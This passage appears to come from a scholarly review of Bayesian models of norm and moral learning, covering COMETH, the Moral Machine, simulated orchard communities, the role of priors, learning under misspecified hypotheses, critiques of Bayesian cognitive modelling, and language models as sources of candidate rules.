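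For each kind of act, COMETH groups scenarios into contexts by how people judged them. It takes one scenario at a time and compares its spread of judgments with those of the existing contexts. The scenario joins the closest context if the two are similar enough, and otherwise starts a new one. A later step merges contexts that have become alike. A language model then lists features that the scenarios in a context share, such as an armed attacker, and COMETH learns how strongly each feature indicates each context. To predict the verdict on a scenario, COMETH uses its features to find the most likely context and gives that context's most common judgment.

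In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn at night. About 59% of participants supported the farmer, 24% were neutral and 18% blamed him. COMETH placed the scenario in a context where those shares averaged 59%, 33% and 8%.

These percentages correspond to 10, 4 and 3 people out of 17, as you would expect if the 101 participants were divided among six sets of scenarios. Each scenario's profile therefore rests on very few judgments. COMETH adds a scenario to a context only if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is below 0.12. By a rough calculation, 17 answers drawn at random from a context's own distribution would exceed that threshold about one time in eight, and the scenario would be wrongly split off. The merging step can undo such splits, and in a control test on noisy samples from one distribution, COMETH correctly produced a single context. Real differences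 between contexts could still be hard to tell from chance.

COMETH's predictions matched the majority judgment about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for language models that judged the scenarios directly. With three possible judgments, random guessing would score 33%, so the language models are a very weak baseline. A rule that always gave the most common verdict for each kind of act would be a stronger one.

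COMETH uses fixed thresholds instead of a prior over the number of contexts, so it is not a Bayesian learner. It also models the distribution of opinion in a population, not any one person's values, so it can't predict whether the 18% who blamed the farmer would also blame a homeowner.

### What pairwise choices leave out

Each Moral Machine question requires the respondent to choose one of two outcomes. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that this format loses information in two ways, however many choices people make.

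Some preferences are about the whole pattern of decisions. Suppose a respondent thinks that cars should spare men and women equally often when nothing else separates them. They can't express this in a single dilemma between one man and one woman. They might pick the woman 7 times out of 13, and a model without a prior would infer a small weight of 0.15 in favour of women. A car that always chose the outcome with the higher value would then save the woman every time, contrary to what the respondent wanted. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* turns weights into decisions in this all-or-nothing way. Flanigan and Si prove that a learner can't infer the most strongly pattern-dependent priorities from single comparisons at all, even if it knows that they might exist.

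Forced choices also hide conflict. A person choosing between their mother and 1,000 strangers may have two strong convictions that they can't rank, while a person choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag has no conviction either way. Both might answer at random, in which case the Boltzmann rule would assign a utility difference of zero to each choice. Flanigan and Si show that standard choice models of this kind are exactly the special case in which people's priorities never depend on other decisions and always reduce to a single score.

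A Bayesian learner chose which questions to ask simulated people who sometimes felt torn. When these people resolved the conflict in ways that didn't match the learner's assumptions, such as always following one favourite priority, the learner made large errors on some measures and modest ones on others. Letting people report that they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed, because an undecided answer is evidence that the two options are close in value or that the person's priorities favour different options. A proposed next step is to ask people to state their priorities in words and use those to interpret their choices.

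## What the priors build in, and how many observations the models need

Kim and colleagues and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues both describe their data as sparse, but the first model learned from eight answers per person and the second from up to 2,000 decisions by a society of 20. In other cases, the only observation is a single dropped piece of paper. The table compares the observations in each of the six cases with what the learner started with.

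| Case | What the learner infers | Hypothesis space | Prior | Known beforehand | Observations | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trays and litter | Whether a norm exists | Norm or no norm, plus a yes-or-no desire for each person | Average ratings from other participants | The norm's wording; how likely each act is with and without it | One act and at most one reaction | 200 adults |
| Scope of a rule | Whether it covers omissions, or outsiders | A narrow rule and a broad one | Even odds in the ribbon-island model | Which cases each rule covers; which acts broke it | One violation or four | Adults and children |
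| Routes on a graph | Which norms are in force | Every norm of six forms that the graph allows | Odds of 0.5 on each, against no norms | Others' goals and possible plans; rates of compliance and sanctions | Up to 100 trips | Simulated agents |
| The orchard | Which norms are in force | 68 rules, in any combination | 5% for each rule | Others' rewards and way of planning; how the world works | 300 steps by three agents, or 900 actions | Simulated agents |
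| The society of 20 | How much people value one another | Six weights per person, plus hidden friendships and cooperators | Weights vary around a group norm; friendships are rare | Who is kin; who is in which group; everyone's gains and losses | 500 to 2,000 decisions | Simulated agents |
| The Moral Machine | How people rank victims | 18 weights per person | Weights vary around a group average | The 18 features | Eight answers each from 4 to 128 people | Website users' answers |

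The counts in the sixth column are not directly comparable, because an observation is informative only if the hypotheses assign it different probabilities. A horn in the kitchen can therefore be more informative than hundreds of steps in the orchard.

### Where the saving comes from

A fairer comparison is to count how many times the evidence has to double the odds on the right answer. Each doubling is one bit of evidence. A learner who starts at even odds needs a little over four bits to be 95% sure.

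The experiments on people required participants to infer very little. Tan and Ong's participants only had to judge whether a norm existed, and the researchers had already stated that norm. On the ribbon island, there were two rules to choose from. Under the size principle, four offenders from the small group doubled the odds of the narrower rule about nine times. One to four observations are enough when the list of possible rules is this short.

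The orchard newcomer faces a much longer list, with $2^{68}$ possible sets of rules. A learner that considered them all equally likely would need 68 doublings to single out the right one. But Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer starts with a 5% belief in each rule, which gives the community's actual set of five norms a prior probability of about 1 in 80 million, so finding it takes only 26 doublings. Assuming that most candidate rules are not in force therefore cuts the number of doublings by more than half. The same assumption would slow a newcomer to a stricter community, who would need about 90 doublings if 20 of the 68 rules were in force.

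The newcomer also needs fewer observations of each neighbour because it assumes that everyone follows the same norms, so it can pool their behaviour. In the simplified model of the orchard, it needs to see about ten refusals of a forbidden apple worth 1 to become confident of the ban. With three neighbours, three or four refusals from each are enough. If each neighbour might have different rules, it would need about ten from each.

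The newcomer's knowledge of the others' rewards matters just as much, because without it a refusal might only mean that somebody dislikes apples. In Cranefield and colleagues' model, sanctions do the most to reduce the number of observations needed. With the rates they used, one sanction at the moment of a violation is worth more than six doublings.

The two models of weights need fewer observations because they have fewer numbers to estimate. In the society of 20, 500 decisions provide about 1.3 observations for each of the 380 weights between individuals, but five for each of the 100 weights on principles. The group norms add information that several people share.

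The Moral Machine model needs its group level even more, because each respondent's eight yes-or-no answers supply at most eight bits about 18 weights. But the group level also has to be estimated. It consists of 18 averages and 171 variances and covariances, which describe how the weights vary across people and correlate with one another. With 128 respondents there are 1,024 answers, or about five for each of these 189 numbers. With four respondents there are only 32 answers for all of them. In the smallest groups, most of the model's information about Moral Machine users must come from the researchers' prior.

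### Why a flat prior is not neutral

Oldenburg and Tan gave every rule the same prior probability, which favours the kinds of rule that appear on the list many times. There are 21 versions of the duty to clean the river, which differ in how dirty the river must be and who must clean it. A learner that treats the rules as independent therefore starts out 66% sure that somebody has a duty to clean, but only 5% sure of the single rule about punishing offenders. Finer steps for the dirt thresholds would have made the learner even surer about cleaning before it saw anyone clean.

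The Boltzmann rule has a similar fault, since adding an identical tray rack raises the predicted probability that someone returns their tray. Both results depend on how the modeler divides up the possibilities.

Cranefield and colleagues gave each candidate norm prior odds of 0.5 relative to there being no norms. If the candidates were rival hypotheses, a list of 2,000 would leave only about a 0.1% chance of no norms. This isn't a problem for their method, because the observer only ranks the candidates, and they point out that the exact prior odds don't matter for ranking. The prior odds would matter if a robot had to decide whether a building had any norms at all.

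Fairly few observations can overcome a low prior, as long as it isn't zero. The next table uses the simplified orchard again, where each refusal of an apple worth 1 multiplies the odds of a ban by 1.86.

| Initial belief in the ban | Refusals needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 5% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 16 |
| One in a million | 28 |
| Zero | No number is enough |

Cutting the rule's prior probability from 5% to one in a million, a factor of 50,000, less than triples the number of observations the model needs to learn it. If the rule is left out of the model's hypotheses altogether, the model can't learn it from any number of observations.

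### Growing sure of a false rule

Suppose the cafeteria's norm of returning trays applies only to diners under 30. They return their trays 90% of the time, and older diners do so 30% of the time. A visitor considers only two hypotheses, that everyone must return their tray, in which case 90% of diners will, or that there is no norm, in which case 30% will.

The visitor comes at lunch, when 15 of the 20 diners are under 30. Fourteen of the younger diners and one older diner return their trays. Each return multiplies the odds on the universal norm by 3, and each abandoned tray divides them by 7. A visitor who began at even odds therefore ends at $3^{15}/7^{5}$, or about 850 to 1, and is 99.9% sure of a universal norm that doesn't exist.

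Another visitor comes in the evening, when only 5 of the 20 diners are under 30, and sees nine trays returned. This visitor's odds are about 100,000 to 1 against any norm. Both visitors are almost certain but wrong, and watching more diners at the same time of day would only make them more confident.

The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 that this is what to expect. Under fairly general conditions, a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all false ends up believing whichever comes closest to predicting the data correctly. If the observations are independent, the odds between two hypotheses grow at a steady rate:

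$$\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{P(D\mid h_1)}{P(D\mid h_2)}\;\to\;K(h_2)-K(h_1),\qquad K(h)=\sum_x p^*(x)\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_h(x)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations, $p^*(x)$ is the true probability of observation $x$, and $p_h(x)$ is its probability under hypothesis $h$. $K(h)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly $h$ predicts the observations, and is zero only if $h$ gets every probability right. In the lunch example, it is 0.09 for the universal norm and 0.43 for no norm. The 0.34 difference multiplies the odds in favor of the universal norm by 1.4 with each diner. The learner's confidence depends on this difference, so it can become extreme even when neither hypothesis is accurate.

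The lunchtime visitor could see the diners' ages, and that evidence would have corrected the mistake. What happened at lunch is 800 times as likely under the rule about the under-30s as under the universal norm. If the visitor's hypotheses had included that rule with a prior of only 1%, and the other two had shared the rest equally, the visitor would have ended up 94% sure of it.

A learner can guard against an incomplete list of hypotheses by adding one that fits almost anything. For example, the visitor could allow that people return trays at some unknown rate, with every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. After 20 lunchtime diners, this hypothesis leads the universal norm by only 1.5 to 1. After 80 diners, if 60 return their trays, it leads by about 190 to 1. The visitor would then know that the original list was missing something, but not what. The "no norm" model in Murali and colleagues'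 study of international politics has a similar role, because each norm has to improve on a statistical model that already predicts events fairly well.

### When the learner misunderstands other people

A learner can also go wrong, even when the true rule is among those it considers, if it misunderstands why people act. Ambuehl and colleagues give examples from economics. A firm that advertises every December thinks its campaign caused the extra sales, when the holidays might have brought them anyway. A worker with a hostile manager blames a low bonus on their own lack of effort, and so never looks for another job.

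A visitor to a cafeteria can easily overestimate the evidence for a norm by assuming that diners act independently. Suppose ten colleagues eat together, the first returns a tray, and the other nine copy the first. If 80% of diners return their trays under a norm and 30% do so without one, the first return raises the odds on a norm by a factor of 2.7, and the other nine add no evidence. A visitor who treats the returns as ten separate decisions would conclude that the odds had risen 18,000-fold. The orchard learners who mistook each other's experiments for knowledge made a related error.

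Cranefield and colleagues suggest that a newcomer that knows nothing about how others plan may have to assume that other agents are like itself. This is a reasonable start, but the newcomer would mistake every difference between its own tastes and the community's for a norm.

More data does not necessarily help a learner with the wrong assumptions, whether or not it is Bayesian. In Cranefield and colleagues' comparison, when 1% of trips ignored the norms, the precision of Oren and Meneguzzi's non-Bayesian method fell from 60% after one trip to zero after five.

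There is less evidence about how people behave when their model is mistaken. According to Ambuehl and colleagues, the economic work is still largely theoretical, while cognitive scientists have concentrated on how people learn the world's actual structure. The fourth study by Radkani and colleagues is relevant because repeated punishments left some observers disagreeing more about the authority than they had at the start.

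### Can a Bayesian model fit anything?

If the results depend so much on the modeller's assumptions, perhaps a modeller can get any result by choosing the right ones. Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2011) made this complaint in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, arguing that many Bayesian models of the mind have too few constraints because modellers seldom measure the environment they assume and ignore evidence about how people process information. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, added that modellers can change the priors, likelihoods and utility functions after seeing the data, and that Bayesian models rarely predict behaviour better than simpler alternatives.

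The problem is easy to see when there are two hypotheses. If a participant ends up with certain odds on a rule, and the evidence has a certain likelihood ratio, then a prior always exists that makes the model exactly right:

$$\text{prior odds needed}=\frac{\text{odds the participant reports}}{\text{likelihood ratio}}$$

Partington and colleagues ran four conditions on the ribbon island, and no single prior reproduces the adults' answers in all of them. The prior odds needed in favour of an inclusive rule are about 2 to 1 when the offenders' group made up 80% of the population, but about 240 to 1 when it made up 20%. A study with only the 80% condition could have reported a perfect fit and plausibly attributed it to a mild preference for inclusive rules.

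Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater, Dennis Norris and Alexandre Pouget (2012) replied to Bowers and Davis in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*. They argued that the critics had misdescribed what Bayesian modellers are trying to do and had not compared the approach with specific alternatives. On their view, Bayesian inference is a framework for stating theories, so a single experiment can refute a particular model with a particular prior but not the framework itself. For example, the model with even odds failed on the ribbon island. This reply works only if the modeller fixes the prior before looking at the answers or uses one prior for many conditions.

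Of the six cases, Tan and Ong's is the least open to the objection, because other participants supplied the priors and likelihoods. Tan and Ong were free to choose only the causal model, and the best one differed between trays and litter.

Kim and colleagues avoid this problem in a different way. Their model learns each group's average from data and is tested on answers it has not seen, so a badly chosen prior would show up as poor predictions. Their finding that people take longer over close decisions also addresses Jones and Love's point about processing. But Kim and colleagues chose the 18 features by hand and compared the model only with simpler versions of itself.

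The act-based and parochial rules are a mixed case. The size principle predicts the direction of the effect of group size whatever the prior, and the adults' answers moved in that direction. Predicting how large the effect is requires a prior, and no single prior predicted it correctly.

The three simulation studies don't fit human behaviour, so they can't overfit it. This protects the work on agent societies from the overfitting criticism, since that work aims to build agents that behave well. Cranefield and colleagues also compared their method with two non-Bayesian ones, as Bowers and Davis would want. The criticism applies more to Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, who want to explain how people acquire moral values. They say that details such as the normal prior don't affect their main results, and they commit only to the general structure. But as they treat more details as optional, fewer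 observations could count against the model.

Another dispute is over why many people do badly at textbook problems about belief updating. When they hear that a woman has had a positive mammogram, for example, they overestimate the chance that she has cancer because they overlook how rare it is. Ambuehl and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made this mistake less often when the problem explained that harmless cysts can cause a positive result. They suggest that people may do badly on some of these problems because they lack an intuitive causal story. A critic could reply that this defence can excuse any failure, since researchers can always say people had a different causal story in mind. To rule that out, researchers have to find out what people believe about the causes before testing their inferences, as Tan and Ong did for trays and litter.

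### Where the candidate rules come from

Even when researchers measure the prior, they still have to decide which rules or features the learner can consider. Oldenburg and Tan acknowledge that their format, which combines up to three conditions in a rule, suits some norms better than others. They think rituals and practices may be better represented as habits or skills. It would be hard, for example, to write a rule that captured how to greet a neighbour gracefully.

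Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare moral learning to a theory of language learning in which every child is born with the same grammatical principles and learns only how their language sets them. Similarly, people everywhere would have the same six moral principles, and cultures would differ in how they weight them. This makes learning fast, but such a learner could never discover a seventh principle, such as that people should get what they deserve. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also allow that people could learn the principles from a richer set of possibilities.

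Kim and colleagues suggest how a learner might work out its own features. Instead of a fixed table that marks a female doctor as both "female" and "doctor", the learner would have a prior over all possible tables. One such prior is the Indian buffet process. It gets its name from a story in which diners (here, the characters in the dilemmas) pass along a buffet with endlessly many dishes (the features):

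- The first diner takes a random number of dishes, $\alpha$ on average.
- Diner $n$ takes each dish that $m$ earlier diners chose with probability $m/n$, then tries about $\alpha/n$ new ones.

In the Indian buffet process, characters are diners and features are dishes. Diners tend to choose popular dishes, but there is always a chance of a new one. After $n$ diners, the expected number of dishes is $\alpha(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n)$. With $\alpha=5$ and 20 characters, this comes to 18 features, the same number that Kim and colleagues wrote by hand. They proposed learning features this way as future work and did not test it. Eight answers per person already provide little information about 18 known features, so a learner that also had to find the features would need to pool answers from many more people. The features it found would also have no names.

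Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, took a different approach to the same Moral Machine data. They note that experiments on moral judgment often identify principles that matter to people but can't predict what people will do when those principles conflict. Their procedure repeatedly uses machine learning to improve a model while keeping it interpretable. It relies on a very large dataset, so it can't explain how a child would find moral principles from little data, though it can supply those principles to a learner that has little data.

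### Language models as a source of rules and priors

Language models have absorbed a great deal of what people write about how to behave, so they could suggest rules that no researcher would think to list. Oldenburg and Tan propose several uses for them:

- A language model could supply the prior, by rating how plausible each norm is before the learner sees anyone act.
- It could read a statement about a norm, such as a sign or a reprimand, and turn it into beliefs about which norms are in force.
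- It could judge whether a given act complies with a norm written in ordinary language.
- It could translate legal documents into formal rules that a planning program can use.

They did not test any of these.

Kevin Ellis's *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) tests the same basic idea on problems about numbers and sets rather than norms. A language model proposes hypotheses in ordinary words, and the program weighs each one by its prior and its likelihood. Ellis estimated the prior from human judgments, and the system could then predict how people generalise from examples. This design has an advantage in the debate over flexibility, since the modeller neither writes the list of hypotheses nor guesses the prior.

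Language models can also be poor at weighing new evidence, which is a reason to leave that step to Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could work out a user's preferences over several rounds of recommendations. The models' predictions improved less with new information than those of people or an ideal Bayesian learner. The agent in *NormGym* that kept a false belief through 173 contrary observations had much the same weakness. Training the models to imitate an ideal Bayesian learner helped, including on tasks outside the training.

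In recent work on norms and moral judgment, language models do parts of this job. They list the alternative actions in Chen and colleagues' model of relationships, name the features of moral contexts in COMETH, and propose whole norms in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. None of these systems does Bayesian updating over norms that a language model proposed.

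If the orchard newcomer worked that way, the language model's ratings would change how quickly it learned. A language model might rate a cleaner's duty to clean the river at 50% and a ban on moving while facing east at one in a million. By the earlier table, the newcomer would need about half as many observations to learn a rule with the first rating and nearly three times as many to learn one with the second. It would probably adopt fewer of the odd rules that nobody in the orchard followed, but it would also be slow to learn rules that a community did follow but that seemed pointless to outsiders. Some of the norms that emerged in the orchard were of that kind. The ratings would help less with overlapping rules, since a language model has no basis for rating a rule to start cleaning at 30% dirt above one to start at 35%.

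Using the same observations to propose rules and to test them can make the learner overconfident. Suppose the learner records ten acts as allowed or forbidden, and a rule with no connection to the community has a 50% chance of matching each one. Such a rule has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching all ten. A language model that considered 1,000 unrelated rules and proposed only the best would have a 62% chance of finding one that fits perfectly. If the learner then gave that rule an ordinary prior and counted the same ten acts as evidence, it would become confident in a coincidence. The simplest safeguards are to ask the language model for rules before showing it any of the behaviour, or to test the rules on new behaviour.

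Asking a language model for the prior would not fully answer Bowers and Davis's objection either. The modeller could no longer choose the numbers directly, but could still try different language models and question wordings and keep the version that fitted best. Tan and Ong's method suggests checking the language model's ratings against people's ratings on the same questions.
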